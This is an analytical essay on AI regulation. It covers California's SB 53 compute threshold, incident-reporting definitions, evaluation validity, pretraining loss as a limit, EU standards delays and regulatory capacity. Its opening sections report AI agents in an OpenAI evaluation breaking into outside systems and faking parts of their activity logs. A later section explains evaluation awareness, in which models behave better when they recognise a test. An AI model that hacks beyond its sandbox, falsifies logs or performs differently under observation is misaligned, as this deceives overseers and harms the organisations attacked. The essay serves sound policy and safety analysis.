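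Later findings made the episode look worse. According to Mission Local, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an unauthorized message board, about 700 of them had joined the attack, and some had faked parts of their own activity logs. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored. This differs slightly from early accounts, in which they wanted the answers.

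OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily on 21 July. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local does not quote Snow explaining which part of the threshold the hack failed to meet. It could have been the compute cutoff, the unreleased status of one of the models, or the definition of an incident.

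The compute threshold is the least likely reason the law failed. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, and after Anthropic's disclosure it would be rash to assume that both exceeded 10^26 operations. But nobody involved has argued that the models fell below the threshold, and Arnold and Llerena treat both as frontier models. If neither model exceeded it, the threshold would be a second reason the law failed.

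The more powerful model's unreleased status doesn't explain it either. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, so there was none for this one, but incident reporting doesn't depend on release. The law's definition of a frontier model mentions training but not deployment, and the official incident form must ask whether the incident was "associated with internal use of a frontier model", a question that would be pointless if internal incidents didn't count.

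That leaves the definition of a "critical safety incident". SB 53 lists four kinds.

| Kind of incident | What else the law requires | The break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights (its adjustable numbers), or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | A risk on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Far smaller |
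| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring | "Materially increased catastrophic risk", and no evaluation designed to elicit the deception | Disputed |

Losing control of a model is therefore reportable only once someone is hurt. The only clause that could have covered the break-in is the one on deceiving the developer, which lawyers and journalists read differently. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and their reading seems stronger. The exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking inside a sandbox.

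Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena were also unsure that the agents had deceived anyone, because public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs, which became public in late August, after Snow spoke, make it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive.

The remaining requirement is that the incident demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena expected this to be the hardest to satisfy, since the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of mass casualties. They also point out that the requirement is backwards, because officials need a report to judge how risky an incident was, yet the developer has to judge the risk before it knows whether it must report.

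The demanding part of the definition is in effect an unvalidated risk measure, because there is no agreed method for showing that a particular incident raised the risk of catastrophe. A cruder trigger would have worked better here. A rule that developers must report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to another company's systems would have covered the break-in without anyone estimating a risk. It would also have covered incidents that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, in which agents got into outside systems and which Mission Local says SB 53 also missed. Such a rule would include some trivial cases, but developers would only have to send the state a short form.

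California's response also suggests that the fault lies in the definition. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends, among other changes, that the state expand incident reporting. The announcement doesn't specify which clause of SB 53 failed. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

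Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. SB 1047 also set its threshold at 10^26 operations, so if he is right, the difference in coverage came from its other provisions.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* records that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the break-in. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, concludes that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, though similar ones in future may not be. A law with a compute threshold can therefore lead a company to report such an incident. Europe is only a partial comparison, because its threshold is ten times lower and the models are more likely to have exceeded it.

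None of this shows that training compute is a good measure of danger. The evaluation was dangerous because the filters were disabled, the sandbox was flawed and hundreds of agents were working together, and all three conditions could have changed overnight without any additional training. This illustrates Ord's point about deployment: the number of copies of a model a company runs, and what it lets them do, can matter as much as how it trained them. At most, compute could have identified OpenAI as a company to watch, which was already clear without a formula.

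OpenAI's own capability threshold provided information that a count of operations could not, though it came late. Fortune (2026) reported that, less than a month after disclosing the break-in, the company said an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work with the model.

### What compute still does well

Training compute tracks capability best among models from the same period. When two developers use similar methods and data, the one that trains with more compute will usually get the more capable model, and Epoch AI still calls compute a useful proxy for capability. Most of the failures above come from comparing models across years, or between developers whose methods differ widely. Officials could reduce the errors across years by revising the threshold often, but revisions would not help with differences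 in method.

It also spares small developers, which California's legislators wanted. The statute's findings refer to following the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies", and Brookings says the law applies to only a handful of actors.

According to a California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft, amendments added a $100 million revenue threshold to the compute threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The final law raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. Legislators were right to add it. If the price of computation halves every two years, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 costs about $35 million in 2026, which a well-funded startup can afford. The compute threshold now mostly protects universities and very small companies, so startups need the revenue threshold to protect them.

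A threshold can spare small developers without identifying dangerous models. According to the same findings, models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need another law. This may happen soon, because efficiency is improving several times over each year.

A compute threshold can take effect earlier than any test of a finished model. SB 53 applies from the start of a training run that a company intends to take past 10^26 operations, months before there is a finished model to evaluate. From then on, the company may not mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk or retaliate against covered employees who report a serious danger to the authorities.

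## What a validated measure would be and whether waiting produces one

Training compute is a poor enough way to sort models that a lawmaker could reasonably prefer no threshold until researchers have built a better measure and shown that it works. Showing this takes evidence that the measure captures the property officials care about, predicts what happens outside the test, and keeps doing both once companies have a reason to want a good score.

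### What makes a measure valid

A survey of Anthropic's staff shows how a measure can miss the property it is meant to capture. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and it cited a survey about how employees used the model. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed the argument and found the survey to be weak evidence about the risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument dealt with full automation, although a model that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it could be dangerous too.

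METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields and nobody had reported it doing so. But the survey was not a valid measure, and although its result was correct for this model, it could easily have been wrong for the next one.

It is harder to establish whether a measure predicts real outcomes. METR's best-known measure is a graph of the longest tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are a poor sample of real work. Of the 170 tasks, 66 take a person 30 seconds or less, 97 come from a single set of software exercises, and only seven are complex research problems that take at least eight hours. METR had also tested models on tasks it acknowledged were closer to what software engineers do, and Transformer argues that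 METR should have made those results the headline. A model's score on neat exercises may still predict how well it does messier real work, but somebody has to check this in workplaces.

For catastrophes, such a check is close to impossible. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. Evaluators therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. They would need about three billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets the aviation standard of one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can run trials of a biological attack, so evaluators test steps toward one, such as whether a model can correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure. They then have to argue that success at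 the step makes the attack more likely.

The remaining problem is gaming, which with AI can be done by both the developer and the model. A model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in 2 percent of them. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real situations but recognizes 95 percent of tests, they will see only 0.5 percent and may conclude that the new model is four times safer.

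Evaluators cannot easily correct for this, because they would need to know how often the model recognized the test, and its output does not always show when it did. The error can also go the other way, if a model breaks rules in a test because it treats the scenario as fake. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects evaluation awareness to keep increasing as models improve and today's main methods of auditing a model's alignment to become less effective. If so, a safety test that researchers validated on one generation of models may not be valid for the next. A count of training operations at least does not have this weakness, since a model cannot change how much computation went into training it.

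### What the case for waiting assumes

The case for having legislatures wait depends on three predictions: that a measure meeting these standards is coming, that it will arrive before the harm it is meant to help prevent, and that researchers can build it without a law requiring developers to share information. A measure that arrives after the harm cannot help prevent it, and one that only the developer can calculate gives a regulator little to enforce.

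Researchers have validated a measure for a narrower kind of AI against known answers, which is somewhat encouraging. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, describe RoMA, a method that estimates how often small random changes to an input make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers checked RoMA on collision-avoidance networks of about 300 artificial neurons, small enough for another program to calculate the exact answer. The estimates were within 1 percent of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours and did not finish within a day on slightly larger networks.

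RoMA does not carry over to the dangers that compute thresholds are meant to address. It measures accidental errors, and Levy and Perl note that its creators make no claim about deliberate attacks. A classifier's output can also be checked against a right answer, but no program calculates exactly how much a chatbot would help a terrorist. Chatbots' results also depend on wording. In research that Levy and Perl cite, small changes to a prompt's form switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time.

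Levy and Perl also point out that measurement research cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Under their proposal, a public authority first sets the acceptable probability of failure, and only then do engineers test whether a system meets it. They find that no major framework, including the EU AI Act, states an acceptable level of risk in numbers. Choosing that level is a political decision about how much danger to tolerate and for what benefit, so a legislature that waits for scientists to deliver a finished threshold is partly waiting for a decision it has to make itself.

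### Pretraining loss as a candidate

The most serious recent candidate for a better measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the long first stage of its training. Testers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability *p* it assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity, the other common form of the measure, is *e* raised to the loss. That model's perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

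On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not train past a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. He also published the losses of OpenAI's own models, although this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. The limits would be voluntary, but a legislature could use the same number as a legal threshold.

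Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects better methods, which a count of operations misses. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus considered loss a much better guide than compute alone (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. It is less certain what this acceleration means. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, and acknowledged that the set was small. Toby Ord worried that the change in slope might be an artifact of the measurement.

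Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's curve, but he listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The most important is that loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and now accounts for much of what models can do. As evidence, he compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures in the table are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

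| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnets predict text about equally well, yet their scores differ by ten points. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that a model's loss suggests the least it can do but not the most it can do, which is what a safety limit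 needs to be based on.

These scores are not a validated measure either. They come from benchmarks, the company that calculated them prefers this kind of index to loss, and nobody has shown that ten points on the scale mean a particular increase in danger. The table shows only that two measures disagree, but it is hard to believe that loss is the right one. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but few people who used both would call them about equally capable.

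The next drawback Kaplan raised is gaming. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he argued that a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse while the model stayed just as strong, with almost no downside for the company. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. If a developer builds a model that never outputs the letter Z, the model assigns a probability of zero to every Z in the test text. The loss is then infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite, so the model would pass any limit while remaining extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, and they think it might be unclear whether some changes in training count as gaming.

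The number can also mislead when nobody is cheating. Developers split text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with values of −ln *p* that add up to 900 for each. If one developer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses are 0.90 and 0.75, and the second model looks much closer to the limit. OpenAI staff answered that this is easy to adjust for, and they seem right. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this particular problem, and a third party could test every company's models on the same text.

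Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models with unintended behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit on loss could make models more dangerous at a given level of capability. The objection is weaker for compute thresholds, because the American ones count the operations used in reinforcement learning.

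Larsen and colleagues say Pachocki himself had already named four problems with limiting loss, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the neglect of everything after pretraining. They still favor such a limit if a reasonable third party administers it, because it would slow development somewhat and the parties could improve it as they found its faults. So people who worry about how far AI has already come are arguing for adopting an imperfect measure, even though loss was supposed to be a better measure than compute.

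These events somewhat support the prediction that better measures are coming. Within two weeks, two rival companies published data they normally keep secret, and outsiders found most of the weak points. But the result was a list of more candidate measures. Kaplan wants to track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Each would need its own validation, and the test of evading monitoring is especially vulnerable to evaluation awareness.

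### How long the EU waited for standards

The European Union has already tried making duties depend on unfinished technical work. Apart from its rules for general-purpose models, the AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. Developers of these systems have to manage risks, control the quality of their data and keep records, among other duties. The Act states the duties in general terms and leaves the details to harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law.

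The Commission asked two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. The standards were due by the end of April 2025, which would have given companies about 15 months to prepare before the duties were set to start on 2 August 2026. The bodies missed the deadline. In November 2025, the Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus to delay the duties until standards or other support were available, but no later than 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties.

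Under the Commission's final dates, companies would start following the rules 16 to 24 months late. That would be four and a half to just over five years after the Commission asked for the standards. The duties that depended on the crude threshold of 10^25 operations began on schedule in August 2025.

This is only a partial guide to how long a measure of catastrophic risk would take. Most of the standards describe how a company should organize its work, and dozens of national delegations and companies have to agree on them, which takes time for reasons unrelated to science. A small research group can publish a new test in months. On the other hand, the standards bodies did not have to discover how to measure anything as obscure as a model's contribution to a biological attack, and they had a formal request, a deadline and a law that depended on their work. They would have been under less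 pressure to finish if the legislature had passed nothing.

Opponents of early rules can cite the same history. Companies spent years preparing to meet requirements that nobody had fully specified, and then the deadline moved. Waiting for a standard makes sense when the content of a duty depends on it, but makes less sense for a duty to notify an agency or report an accident, which a company can carry out without one.

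AI progress also affects how long a measure stays useful. If researchers take three years to validate a test, they will finish with evidence about models that are three years old. METR's estimates for Anthropic suggest that the company's models improved about as much in the year to October 2026 as they would have in two years at the earlier pace. They also suggest that the company's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models score too near the top for the tests to tell them apart.

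### What METR learned inside Anthropic

Those estimates come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is also the best evidence on how far researchers can get without legal powers. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. Outsiders can normally see a developer's progress only through the models it releases. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 people and examining data on internal benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

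METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in capability scores implied a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so a regulator who tracked only compute would have missed it.

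When internal data on Anthropic's unreleased models is included, one can no longer argue that progress jumped once, with the model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at the company's public models could have argued this.

The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which is sensible and perhaps even a good reason to readers concerned about safety. But the public still has to trust METR's judgment of evidence that METR says had several plausible interpretations.

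Anthropic could also change what METR examined. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also disclosed that criticizing redactions might affect its future access to companies. Its bluntness about the redactions suggests that it did honest work despite this, but the next evaluator may be more cautious.

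A second document from the same project shows how secrecy can hide uncertainty about whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that greatly accelerates research. The company's public risk report of August 2026 said that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just under two and describing a speed-up above two as plausible. Using figures in that version, METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

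METR's confidence interval was so wide that nobody could say for sure whether the true figure was above or below two. Any regulator using the measure would have this problem, no matter how good their access. But the public report gave readers only the simpler part of what the company believed, and only an outsider with the private version could discover that.

Voluntary access therefore produced a lot. METR calls this assessment high-access, and probably no agency could have extracted as much from an unwilling company in eleven weeks. Anthropic has since offered more. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates compute, and describes plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations. Researchers can clearly develop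 measures through voluntary access.

Validating them for use in law requires more, because a regulator needs a measure that works for every company it covers. Someone has to compare predictions with outcomes at several developers, including unwilling ones, and be able to report an unwelcome result. METR could include other developers only through capability scores, and doing so cut its estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or whether Anthropic's models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Comparable internal data from the rivals would help settle this. A law could require companies to give such data to a regulator in confidence, which would also meet Anthropic's objection to publishing it. Defenders of early thresholds argue that rules produce evidence in this way.

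## Whether early thresholds build regulatory capacity, data and norms

Defenders of early thresholds claim that the duties attached to them bring benefits that waiting cannot. An agency that has to administer a duty hires staff, gains legal powers and learns the subject, which builds regulatory capacity. Mandatory reports provide data that companies would otherwise keep private. A modest duty also makes disclosure a norm, so companies and legislators more readily accept heavier duties later. Any one of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right. For example, an agency could collect excellent reports that its staff can't interpret, or companies could get used to publishing documents that contain no useful information.

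### Evidence-based and evidence-generating policy

The theory behind these claims comes from a dispute over California's SB 1047. In 2024, its opponents called for "evidence-based" policy, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing in part that rules should rest on empirical evidence. That year Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and 16 co-authors took a milder position, calling for a high standard of evidence for the risks behind any "highly committal" policy.

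Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone the ban, but it is a reason to require the label now, because the label produces information.

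On this view, a crude compute threshold is acceptable for steps like registering a model with the government. But Casper and colleagues would want a careful cost-benefit analysis before anyone used one to restrict a model's release.

Casper and colleagues also doubt that the missing evidence will turn up by itself. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions that had led to it. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, since the documents could be used against them in court. A company that looks for problems and records them can therefore be worse off than one that doesn't look. Casper and colleagues would require the records, open them to outside scrutiny, and let courts compare them with those of competitors, so that an unusually thin risk assessment could count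 against a company. The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on outsiders being able to read the documents.

Both camps would let a government require disclosure before the science is settled, but they disagree about when it can go further and restrict what developers do. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), with Bommasani as one of its lead writers. It recommends "evidence-generating policy" because current evidence is so limited. Bommasani and 19 colleagues also discussed how evidence and policy relate in a *Science* article that summer.

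### How "trust but verify" should work

The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and others, published in November 2026, describes how SB 53 should put this theory into practice. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the supporting evidence. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and what they learn informs later laws. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

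SB 53 is weak on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly finds that the law provides for disclosure of companies' intentions, but that managing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance and institutions.

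The critics seem right about SB 53's first year. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, but the law gives the state no inspectors and no right to test a model. California has since started to address this. According to the Governor of California, one newly signed law sets up a framework for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and another creates a state registry of AI auditors. Both laws are too new to have produced results.

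The Carnegie report also comes partly from people who helped design the approach it describes. Singer was a lead writer of the 2025 California report, where "trust but verify" first appeared. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another contributor to the Carnegie report, helped lead the group that produced the California report. He now works at Anthropic.

### Data: what the reports have revealed

The federal government tried mandatory reporting first, under Executive Order 14110. A year after President Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce said companies had reported their plans to train powerful models and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The department had compelled these reports under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require information from industry. No developer had officially reported a model above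 the threshold of 10^26 operations by mid-2024, so the early reports presumably dealt more with plans than with finished models of that size.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring regular reporting on advanced models and large computing clusters (Inside Government Contracts, 2024). The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule, according to ARI. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

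The reports were confidential, and there is no public count of them or public example of a decision that officials based on one. They may still have been useful to officials, but people outside the government can learn almost nothing from this first American experiment with a compute threshold.

SB 53 has produced more public material, because it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect. But the company already had a voluntary policy and had endorsed SB 53, so the requirement should affect it least. A better test would be whether the law made a reluctant company disclose something it had previously kept private, which counting frameworks would not show.

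There is no public figure yet for how many incident reports the Office of Emergency Services has received, and its duty to publish anonymized summaries begins on 1 January 2027. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts from California's public records law the incident reports, the summaries of risk from models that companies use internally, and reports from whistleblowers. Officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. There is good reason for this secrecy, since a report might describe an unfixed security hole, but it also removes much of the outside scrutiny that Casper and colleagues count on to make companies take their documents seriously.

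Companies must submit the summaries of internal risk every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). If five companies kept to the default, the state would have had between 15 and 20 summaries by December 2026. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the free-market Reason Foundation worries that the summaries will become a formality, because companies have to file them even when nothing has changed. Whether they do depends on how the Office of Emergency Services uses them, which it has not yet had to show.

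California learned of the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure, not from a report under SB 53, which counts against the claim that early thresholds give regulators useful data. The EU authorities did receive a notification, which supports the claim, but this is only one incident, and outsiders don't know whether the notification contained anything that OpenAI did not also tell the public.

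### Capacity: staff, powers and experience

The European Union offers the best evidence that creating legal duties leads governments to build the capacity to enforce them. The Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024, about 18 months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and planned for more than 140 staff. Not all of them oversee frontier models, since the office also supports research and European industry. But the Act gave the office legal powers and a fixed date by which it needed staff who could read a risk assessment.

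The duty also led to a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter explains how to assess and reduce systemic risks. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements by some other route, whereas a voluntary code alone would not bind a company that refused to sign it. It is not yet clear how well the office can enforce those requirements, because it has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

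California's Office of Emergency Services, better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, had to create a channel for AI incident reports and decide what counted as an incident. Michael Chen, a researcher who worked on the Carnegie report, has since joined the office. Two years earlier, the office would have been an odd choice to consult on AI safety, but the state's Government Operations Agency consulted it when writing its November 2026 recommendations.

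This is some learning, but the state also brought in four outside experts to advise on the same recommendations, including a former acting director of the White House science office and a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. One hire and a consultation are weak evidence that a reporting duty builds expertise. New York will be a more interesting case because its large developers have to pay for the office that oversees them, and money is the part of capacity that a duty can secure most directly.

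### Norms: whether modest duties made later ones easier

By mid-2026 there was broad agreement on what a frontier developer should do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine bills, codes and proposals and found the same four measures in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing the risks and reducing them.

The laws did not create this agreement, however. CSIS finds that the American bills that passed matched what companies were already doing, while the most demanding bills failed. Twenty companies had made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before any state law existed. A statute that copies existing practice can still bind a company that has fallen behind and stop the others from quietly dropping their promises.

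The stronger version of the norms claim is that early rules make later ones easier to add, and independent audits are a fair test of it. In 2025, legislators removed compulsory third-party evaluations from both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A year later, Illinois adopted compulsory audits in a law otherwise close to California's. The governor signed it two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so that incident can't be the reason. It looks as if Illinois legislators found it easier to add audits because they could take disclosure for granted. But Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find software vulnerabilities on a large scale, had alarmed officials that April, and this may also have influenced the law.

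California itself moved much further, but something other than norms could plausibly explain the change. In September 2026, a month after OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. Under the recommendations that followed in November, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and give officials the power to shut down a model in an emergency.

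A shutdown requirement was one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047. CSIS, whose analysis ran through June 2026, concluded that the idea had lost support and found no such requirement in the newer state bills it examined. Within five months, the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 was promoting a version of the requirement. SB 53's disclosure duties hadn't changed in that time, but AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the order to alarm over such incidents, and the governor's announcement refers to dozens of them.

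So the incidents explain the timing and most of the size of the shift, though SB 53 may explain its form. The governor could present the new proposals as an update to an existing framework, with an agency already receiving reports, which is easier to propose than a new system. This is smaller than the benefit claimed for norms, but it isn't trivial when officials have to act quickly.

Under the norms claim, a reporting rule will lead to a stricter one, and companies that resist modest duties often fear this. Casper and colleagues answer that it would happen only if the reported information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. Their answer is good in principle, but California doesn't really test it, because the accidents persuaded lawmakers there and the mandatory reports stayed confidential.

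### What governments obtained by asking

Governments have built much of the same capacity without a threshold, which weakens the argument above. When Casper and colleagues scored countries against 15 evidence-seeking policies in February 2025, the EU had nine in full and five in part, while the United Kingdom had only one, an institute. That institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and now called the AI Security Institute, had still hired more than 100 technical staff by 2025 and tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. It had no compute threshold to rely on, and no statute required companies to give it access.

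Its American counterpart also works through agreements with developers. Fortune (2026) traces the US AI Safety Institute to Biden's executive order, but the institute's work did not depend on the order's threshold, and the institute survived the order's revocation. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it reached new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements allow its staff to evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

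The table compares these arrangements with the laws that use a threshold.

| Arrangement | Who tests the models | Can officials compel an unwilling developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | The developer, which reported its results | Yes, to report, until January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | The developer, which publishes summaries | Yes, to disclose, but not to allow tests |
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the AI Office if it demands access | Yes |
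| UK AI Security Institute | The institute's own staff | No |
| US CAISI | The center's own staff | No |

The voluntary institutes probably built more technical skill than the American threshold laws did, because people learn more about a model by testing it than by reading its developer's summary. Defenders of thresholds are wrong if they say that only a legal duty in force can build a competent public body.

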